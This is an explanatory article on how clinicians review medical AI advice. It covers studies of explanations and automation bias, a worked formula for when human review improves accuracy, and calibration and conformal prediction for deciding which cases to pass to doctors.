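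| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. With the heat maps, clinicians recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy they had lost, and that difference could be due to chance. The heat maps therefore failed to help clinicians spot the model's errors as regulators had intended.

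Other studies of simple explanations have mostly found small effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when heat maps were added. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses, and AI suggestions influenced them no more with feature scores than without. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to evaluate explanations.

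In a more favourable result from dermatology, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason improved diagnosis (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*). An earlier study of such a system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations raised doctors' trust in the system, which is useful only when the system is right.

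### Gains when the AI is right, losses when it is wrong

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured the effect of explanations separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be correct, saw advice from GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Some saw only the advice, while others also saw written reasons for it. Adding explanations raised the average share of points on the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, but lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong.

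Explanations therefore added 6.3 points in one situation and cost 4.9 in the other. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the average effect is:

6.3*p* − 4.9(1 − *p*) = 11.2*p* − 4.9

Explanations help on average if the AI is right more than about 44% of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2). GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, so explanations helped by 3.3 points on average. The calculation assumes that the gain when the AI is right and the loss when it is wrong would stay the same with a better or worse AI, which the experiment did not test. It also treats gains and losses as equally important. If losses mattered twice as much, the AI would have to be right about 61% of the time for explanations to be worthwhile.

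The average benefit rises as the AI becomes more accurate. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives a benefit of 5.7 points, even though explanations would still make people worse at handling the other 5%, when someone needs to catch an error. The answers students gave before seeing any advice show who gained and who lost.

| Student's first answer | AI advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
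|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Nearly all the benefit went to students who had first chosen the wrong drug. The largest loss was among students who had first chosen the right drug and then switched. These students could have caught the AI's errors, but explanations made them worse at doing so.

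Showing the AI's uncertainty did not solve the problem. Some students saw probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, they did better than students who saw a single recommendation (18.2% against 10.4%), but their score fell to 11.6% when an explanation was added.

### Whether experience protects doctors

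Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the skin study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each, with AI predictions that were right for 10 of the 12. The AI raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Compared with their unaided answers, people who saw an LLM's reasons gained 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. Those who saw only a prediction and a confidence level gained 8.6 points and lost 14.6. The LLM's reasons therefore added 4.8 points to the gain and 6.5 to the loss, so for lay people they would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time.

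The study also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to name the disease in each photograph without a list of options. On their own, they were right only 11.5% of the time. Seeing an AI prediction alone raised their accuracy by about 26 percentage points, and seeing a prediction with an LLM's reasons raised it by about 18. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. They did in this sample, but the 8-point gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that adding explanations makes doctors less accurate.

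Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and they found that medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task. But the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Expertise also protected physicians less when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, especially if it came with an LLM's reasons. However, physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely when they saw an LLM's reasons than when they worked without AI.

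The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from a study of radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 published cases each. One group worked alone and the others had help from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those working alone, and those who saw a plain diagnosis were 7.2 points more accurate. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, helped little.

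Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors find the LLM's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list.

| Format | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasons than with a plain diagnosis, mainly because they accepted more of GPT-4's correct diagnoses. They followed wrong ones about as often. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases rather than 15. The radiologists' improvement remained significant after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not when the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The step-by-step group saw only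 four wrong diagnoses, so the study could reveal little about whether explanations help radiologists catch errors.

### When the reasons are persuasive and wrong

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested misleading explanations on purpose. They gave 111 students who had not begun their main clinical training 25 exam questions. A third of the students had no help, a third saw correct AI explanations, and a third saw plausible explanations for a wrong answer, often built on true premises. Solan (2026), in *Study*, gives the results:

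| Group | Correct answers | Confidence (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 21% | 1.42 |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | 1.92 |

Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by the same amount. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the one the explanation supported, compared with 25% in the group without help. These students were beginners, and 21% is close to what guessing would produce if each question had five options. No group saw a wrong answer without an explanation, so the trial can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of bad advice. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* that the students worked unsupervised in an artificial test.

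The equal rise in confidence fits the mechanism that Khanna and colleagues propose. An explanation can help someone catch errors only if wrong answers come with visibly worse reasons. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 730 are right, and a doctor finds the explanations convincing for 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. She will be convinced by 657 right answers and 243 wrong ones. The answers that convince her are right 73% of the time, the same as all the answers together, so the explanations have not helped her tell right answers from wrong ones.

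If she found only 40% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing, the number of convincing wrong answers would fall to 108. Answers with convincing explanations would then be right 86% of the time and those with unconvincing ones only 31% of the time, so an unconvincing explanation would be a useful warning. Khanna and colleagues argue that LLMs are closer to the first situation, because an LLM writes its reasons to fit its answer and can do so fluently for almost any answer, whereas people often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure. The students still treated good reasoning as a sign of accuracy. When they saw explanations, they changed their answers as if the AI had an accuracy of 88% in cases where it was right and 79% in cases where it was wrong. Its actual accuracy was 73%.

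To help professionals spot errors, an AI system's explanations must be visibly worse when its predictions are wrong, but that is not enough. The biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' study came with heat maps that highlighted the wrong part of the body, and clinicians still followed the models' predictions. A clinician also has to know what the colours mean, compare them with her own knowledge of the disease and be willing to overrule the prediction. Xu similarly told Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, in its piece *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, but a novice may treat it as part of the evidence.

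An explanation is most useful when it contains something a person can check. If an LLM recommends a drug because the patient's kidney function is normal, the doctor can look up the kidney result. That check is useful even if the explanation doesn't describe how the LLM reached its answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues more generally that verification is a safer basis for relying on AI than explanation. That is a reasonable reading of these experiments, though many diagnoses can't be verified quickly.

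### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin thinks that developers should stop explaining opaque models and build readable ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be a readable model with the same outputs, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

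The standard example is a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the computer scientist Rich Caruana recalls taking the rule to the project's doctors. They thought the pattern was probably real, since patients with asthma often went straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

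Nobody could read the neural network to see whether it had learned the same thing about asthma, but Caruana thought it probably had. The team could have corrected for asthma, but they worried more that the network might contain similar patterns that the rules had not revealed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a weighted sum in which they could change the weight for asthma.

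The regression was the safer choice but less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with the neural network's 0.86. London had this sort of loss in mind when he defended accurate opaque models. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that developers often have to trade accuracy for readability.

For tables of patient data, improved models that people can read have since removed much of this trade-off between accuracy and readability. A generalised additive model learns a separate curve for each factor, such as age or blood pressure, and adds the results. It can capture a risk that rises, levels off and rises again, and a doctor can see each curve on a graph. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* trained such models on pneumonia records from 1989 and found them about as accurate as neural networks. Scans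 are harder because a pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin favours networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples and base the prediction on those comparisons. The examples are then part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards, but the network still learns for itself what counts as similar.

Users of a readable model may still miss its mistakes. In 2018 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked lay people to estimate the prices of New York flats using a simple model. People who could see the model's workings were better at predicting its estimates but worse at correcting them when they were badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to absorb. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient may have the same difficulty with twenty curves. The asthma rule, by contrast, was noticed at a project meeting, where researchers and doctors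 had time to ask why a model had learned something so odd.

### What developers and auditors can do with explanations

Explanations are more useful to people who review a whole model than to people who judge one case at a time. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey that found organisations often used explanations internally for troubleshooting rather than showing them to users. A developer can look through hundreds of heat maps for a pattern. If many highlight the lettering at the edge of the X-ray, as happened with networks that seemed to detect COVID-19, the developer can cover the lettering, run the images again and see whether the predictions change.

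That last step means the heat maps don't have to be faithful every time. A developer misled by a map loses an afternoon, whereas a doctor who believes one may treat the wrong disease. A developer who had looked through the heat maps of Jabbour's biased models would have seen bones highlighted repeatedly, while no patient was waiting for a decision. Jabbour recommends finding such bias before a hospital starts using a model.

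Auditors can also use readable models to find problems in the data. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* looked for sudden jumps in the curves for pneumonia patients and found one for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. The risk of death without treatment should rise smoothly with the level, so a sudden change suggests that doctors start treating patients differently at that point. A developer who knows this can avoid mistaking a treatment's benefit for a sign of low risk, which is the error behind the asthma rule. Finding no fault is weaker evidence than finding one, because a heat map or feature score that misdescribes the model can hide a fault.

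## How often human reviewers reject wrong advice

A doctor who reviews an AI system's advice can make two kinds of mistake: accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. Let *f* be the share of correct advice that she follows, and *r* the share of wrong advice that she replaces with the right answer. (Rejecting a wrong diagnosis in favour of another wrong one doesn't count towards *r*.) If the AI is right with probability *a*, the doctor and the AI together are right with probability:

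*af* + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the doctor follows 95% of its correct advice and corrects 30% of its wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, the AI gives correct advice 900 times, and she follows it in 855 and overrules it in 45. It gives wrong advice 100 times, and she corrects 30 of those errors. Together they get 885 cases right, or 88.5%, which is lower than the AI's 90% because her review added 45 errors and removed only 30.

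### When a review improves accuracy

Review raises accuracy only if the doctor corrects more errors than she introduces, so (1 − *a*)*r* must be larger than *a*(1 − *f*). In the example, correct advice is nine times as common as wrong advice and she rejects 5% of the correct advice, so she would have to correct more than 9 × 5% = 45% of the AI's errors. This minimum rises steeply as the AI becomes more accurate.

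| Accuracy of the AI | Share of errors a reviewer must correct if she rejects 5% of correct advice |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 99% | Impossible |

When an AI is right 99% of the time, a doctor who corrects all its errors will still lower accuracy if she rejects more than about 1% of its correct advice.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, but a hospital may not want to. If the doctor's 30 corrections caught cancers the AI had missed and her 45 mistakes led to unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would want her to keep reviewing. The formula also compares her accuracy with that of the AI working alone. If she would be right 80% of the time without advice, reaching 88.5% with it is still a large improvement.

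Rearranging the condition gives a break-even accuracy for the AI of *r* ÷ (*r* + 1 − *f*). A reviewer improves the results if the AI is less accurate than this and worsens them if it is more accurate. For the doctor in the example, the break-even accuracy is about 86%.

### Measured rates for radiologists and pathologists

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own evidence should count against it, lowers *r*. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (Radiological Society of North America, 2023) describes the best-known measurement of it in medicine, an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in a patient's care. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers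 had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to give the system credibility, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the results by level of experience. The last column is calculated from these results using the break-even formula.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
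|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The suggestions were right for 70% of the last 40 mammograms, so only the very experienced radiologists could improve on them, and only slightly. Sánchez warns against applying the figures directly to real screening. Systems in clinical use make far fewer errors, and no patient's treatment depended on the radiologists' answers in the study.

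Radiologists also do worse when software fails to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

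A reviewer's ability to correct wrong advice also depends on the difficulty of the case. *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, an early study of liver cancer, measured pathologists' accuracy with and without a model's predictions.

| Cases | Without the model | Model right | Model wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 92% | 98% | 65% | 97% |
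| Harder | 76% | 95% | 31% | 85% |

The pathologists could have improved on a very accurate model in the easier cases, but in the harder ones they corrected fewer than a third of the model's errors. The model's influence may not explain all of this drop, because the cases a model gets wrong may also be the hardest for people.

Experience sometimes protects doctors better than it did in Dratsch's experiment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans, some of which the AI had marked wrongly. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. The study had too few readers to establish that experts are immune.

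### Trained physicians and planted errors

Hospitals might hope to raise *r* by teaching doctors how AI fails. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group's advice contained no errors. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

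Physicians who received the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. Their average score was about 73%, compared with 85% in the other group, according to the trial's preprint. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases must have been about 23 points lower.

Part of that difference may come from the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of bad advice, because the comparison group had correct advice for all six cases. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. Sánchez also points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled but not whether training reduces the problem.

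Zwaan and colleagues have raised the more basic objection that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, and that the doctors' scores might have fallen just as far if the same flawed notes had come from another source, such as a respected colleague. Sánchez cites good evidence for this. In one experiment, researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

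The objection weakens the claim that doctors defer to machines in particular, but it offers little reassurance to a hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors, because their *r* is low whatever the reason. The reason does affect the choice of remedy, since a course about the weaknesses of AI may not help much if doctors have trouble judging any plausible advice.

A follow-up trial tests reminders at the moment of decision instead. It began in January 2026 with a planned 50 physicians, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Physicians again receive advice on six cases, and half of the advice contains planted errors. One group first sees ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, then a colour indicating confidence beside each recommendation, according to Syfrah, a site that carries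 the trial's registry entry.

The accuracy figure and the colours could have quite different effects. A doctor can't tell from the accuracy figure which recommendations are wrong, and she might accept more of them if the figure is high. A colour can help her only if low confidence is more common when the advice is wrong. That may be true of errors that researchers plant and label, but much less true of the errors a model makes by itself.

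### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor might learn to distrust a bad system by watching what happens to her patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

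The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Drug worked equally for everyone | Drug did not work |
|---|---|---|
| Number of physicians | 105 | 118 |
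| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Barely sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct rating of the drug | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

The physicians' choices help explain how they could see 60 outcomes and still believe the labels. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and to only 11 of the "barely sensitive" patients, of whom about 8 recovered. A physician who remembered only the successes would recall twice as many in the first group, as the AI had led them to expect. To test the labels, physicians had to compare recovery rates with and without the drug, but on average they left only about seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

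Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the system was experimental, and medical training teaches doctors not to depart from a protocol without a strong reason. These reasons justify their prescribing better than their ratings, which they gave after seeing all the outcomes. Some may have misread the scale and reported the 70% recovery rate among treated patients instead of the drug's added benefit. That would explain ratings near 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients, but not the much lower ratings for the others.

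Zwaan's objection applies here too. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a version that did not attribute the labels to an AI. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how they used the drug.

### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Anchoring is a common explanation for why reviewers accept wrong advice. Someone who hears an answer first tends to interpret the evidence to fit it and to adjust too little afterwards. A doctor who reads "probable pneumonia" before she looks at an X-ray may see a faint shadow as infection. The main evidence for this explanation is indirect. Xu and colleagues found that physicians were more vulnerable to wrong advice when they saw the AI's answer first. Anchoring could produce that result, but so could people thinking less for themselves when they see an answer first.

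Time pressure has been easier to test, though mostly on people doing simpler work than diagnosis. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a simulated facial recognition system. They followed the system most when they had the least time. They did not accept significantly more of its errors, but the system made so few that the experiment could easily have missed an increase. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found that time pressure lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mainly because people missed more of the items they were looking for. Hurried doctors probably also check less, but neither experiment shows how much their *r* would fall.

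The rarity of errors may matter more as AI systems improve. A doctor who reviews 20 outputs a day from a system that is wrong 1% of the time will meet about one error in a five-day week. Careful checking will nearly always confirm the system's output, so she has little reason to keep doing it. The experiments with doctors can't test this because errors were so common in them, making up 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's study and affecting half of the flawed group's cases in Qazi's. Frequent errors may have made participants more alert. If so, reviewers in ordinary practice would catch a smaller share of errors than these studies suggest, although there would be far fewer errors to catch.

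Diffused responsibility means that people take less care when they share the blame for a mistake. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu randomly assigned 96 physicians in China to four equal groups and told each group something different about who was responsible. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their answer.

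| Responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 19 points |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 50% | 38 points |
| Reminder when physician and AI disagreed | 72% | 4 points |

Physicians who shared responsibility judged their own accuracy much less well than those who had received no statement about responsibility. They were also less accurate, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Diffused responsibility is a plausible explanation, but it is unconfirmed because Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. Making physicians fully responsible did not help, which gives some reason to doubt that the threat of blame produces careful checking.

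After seeing the advice, physicians in the sharing and reminder groups changed their answers more often than those in the other two groups. The reminder group's final accuracy was 22 points higher than the sharing group's. The number of changes alone can't explain that difference, so the reminders may have helped physicians choose which advice to accept. However, each group had only 24 physicians, and reminders could lose their effect once doctors have seen hundreds of them.

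### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring an AI that is better than they are. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult written cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself.

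The physicians with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but gained almost nothing. Goh and colleagues suggest that some wrote poor prompts, while others dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial tested neither explanation. The second would be another case of anchoring, but the anchor would be the doctor's own diagnosis, and it would lower *f* instead of *r*.

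Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's distrust of an algorithm even after they learn that it is more accurate than they are. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues report in an August 2026 *JAMA* essay that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. They also cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Two of the essay's four authors have financial interests in medical AI, and most of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors comes from simulated cases.

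The *f* and *r* formula shows why this pattern is likely. A more accurate AI gives the reviewer more correct advice to reject and fewer errors to correct, so the same reviewing habits do more harm. Similarly, assisted participants in the face-matching experiment did better than unassisted ones, but worse than the system alone at every level of time pressure.

The same doctor can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias. Suppose she accepts advice only when it sounds plausible to her. She will accept a wrong diagnosis that resembles a case she saw last week, and reject a correct one that names a disease she has never met. Urging her to be more sceptical would raise *r* but also lower *f*. To improve both, she needs some way to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

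### How senior clinicians question a system

Some experienced doctors look for that evidence themselves. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) observed 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians in China using AICare, a system that predicts risks such as premature birth from a patient's records. AICare plots the patient's risk over successive visits and lists the factors that most influenced the prediction. The clinician can open each factor to see how it has changed and compare the patient with others. An LLM also writes a short recommendation.

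Junior clinicians tended to use these displays to organise their own analysis. Senior clinicians opened more of the underlying data and tried to find fault with the prediction, which Zhu and colleagues call "adversarial verification". They followed the risk curve back through the patient's history and compared the listed factors with those they expected to matter. For example, a kidney specialist who sees a high risk score attributed to low blood protein could open the protein results. A steady decline over six months would support the score. A single low reading during an infection, followed by a recovery, would be reason to discount it.

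When a prediction conflicted with a clinician's intuition but had plausible evidence behind it, the clinician often reconsidered the case instead of dismissing the system. Reconsidering cases this way could in principle raise both *f* and *r*.

The AICare study does not show that senior clinicians' questioning of the system caught errors. Clinicians were about as accurate with AICare as without it, although they felt more confident and found the work less demanding. More confidence without more accuracy is a warning sign in a tool meant to support careful checking. Senior clinicians also took slightly longer with the system, but this difference could be due to chance. To find out whether their questioning catches errors, researchers would have to plant wrong predictions in AICare and count how many the senior clinicians corrected and how many correct predictions they rejected.

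## Dividing the work between professional and machine

In the AICare study, senior clinicians decided for themselves which predictions to question. A system can help by showing how likely it is to be wrong in each case. Consider again the doctor who follows 95% of an AI's correct advice and corrects 30% of its errors. Suppose the AI reports high confidence in 800 of 1,000 cases and is right in 98% of them, but is right in only 60% of the other 200. On its own, it gets 904 cases right. If the doctor reviews every case, the total falls to 888. If she reviews only the 200 uncertain ones, it rises to 922. The real gain may be smaller, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for doctors too.

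### Calibrated confidence

This scheme works only if the AI is calibrated, so that answers it gives with 98% confidence are right about 98% of the time. If they are right only 90% of the time, the 800 cases the doctor skips will contain 80 errors instead of 16. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* why neural networks are often poorly calibrated. The network's last step converts its outputs into values between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities, but that step doesn't make them match real frequencies. Developers can adjust the values by comparing them with results from cases kept out of training.

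Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, a model that estimates every patient's risk at 3% is perfectly calibrated, but a nurse can't use it to decide whom to check.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence values into a list of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A hospital needs past cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. With 99 photographs of skin conditions, the method has three steps:

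1. Score each past case. The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If the patient had melanoma and the model gave melanoma 0.70, the score is 0.30.
2. Take a cut-off. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and pick the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, report every diagnosis that scores 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

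If the model gives a new patient 0.55 for melanoma, 0.35 for a harmless mole and 0.10 for a wart, the list of possible diagnoses contains melanoma and the mole. If it gives the mole 0.97, the list contains only the mole. The doctor can take a longer list as a sign to check more carefully.

With *n* past cases and a permitted miss rate of *α*, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The method works because the new patient's score for her true diagnosis, when ranked with the 99 past scores, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the list includes her diagnosis. This holds even for a poor model, though its lists will be long. It does not hold if new patients differ systematically from past ones, which is why conformal intervals failed on Dovelos's surrogates outside their training range.

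### A guarantee about the average patient

A doctor may misread the 90% as the chance that the list is right for the patient in front of her. Hullman and colleagues found this mistake even in published research. The guarantee describes an average over all patients. If 90% of patients get 93.3% coverage and the other 10% get only 60%, the average is 0.9 × 93.3% + 0.1 × 60% = 90%, and the guarantee holds. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no algorithm can extend the guarantee to each individual without assumptions about the data.

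The patients with poor coverage may be the sickest. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease would progress. In one group of volunteers, the standard method had a 90% target but covered only about 83% of follow-up visits by patients with the most severe symptoms, though the 83% is based on just 40 visits. Across the study's two groups of volunteers, coverage for patients at high clinical risk averaged 6 percentage points below target. Average coverage for groups defined by age, sex, education or race was on target, although coverage for the oldest patients was not.

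The obvious remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but small groups don't have enough past cases. With only four past patients, a new one has a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all of them, so even a cut-off at the highest past score gives only 80% coverage. Reaching 95% takes at least 19 past patients. When Zhong and colleagues used separate cut-offs with a 95% target, coverage fell to 58% for people who carried two copies of a high-risk gene. They fixed most of the shortfalls by rotating which patients they held out of training, which gave each group more past cases for its own calibration. They also kept some groups' forecasts at least as wide as the standard method's. The repaired forecasts were often wider. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) warns that methods for protecting subgroups often make the lists of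 diagnoses much longer, and a doctor gets little help from a list of eight.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of past cases, while a hospital usually calibrates only once. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) calibrated a colon-tissue classifier many times with a 90% coverage target. With ten images per calibration, 19% of the calibrations gave less than 85% coverage. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

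### When the AI declines to decide

Abstention means that a system withholds an answer, and deferral means that it passes the case to a person. A hospital might let an AI decide when its conformal list has a single entry and defer other cases to a doctor. The 90% guarantee applies to all lists together, not to single-entry lists alone. Out of 1,000 lists, 100 may lack the right diagnosis. If 600 lists have one entry, all 100 misses could be among them, and the AI would then be right in only 83% of the cases it decides. The hospital therefore has to measure the error rate among the cases it plans to leave to the AI.

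Measuring a system's error rate takes many cases if the errors are rare and serious. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a system that certifies a limit on severe errors only when the evidence is strong enough. It certified a limit of 5% for two of three medical imaging tasks and 1% for none. At 1%, even a perfect record would not have been enough, because the data contained too few severe cases.

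### Four arrangements

Deferral is one of several ways to divide the work.

| Arrangement | What the professional does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI as an extra reader | Reads every case and discusses those the AI flags | Adds work |
| AI sorts cases by risk | Reads every case, but gives low-risk ones less attention | May relax when the AI reports a low risk |
| AI decides clear cases | Reads only the cases the AI passes on | Nobody sees the AI's confident errors |
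| Professional answers first | Commits to an answer, then sees the AI's | Takes longer, and may defend a wrong first answer |

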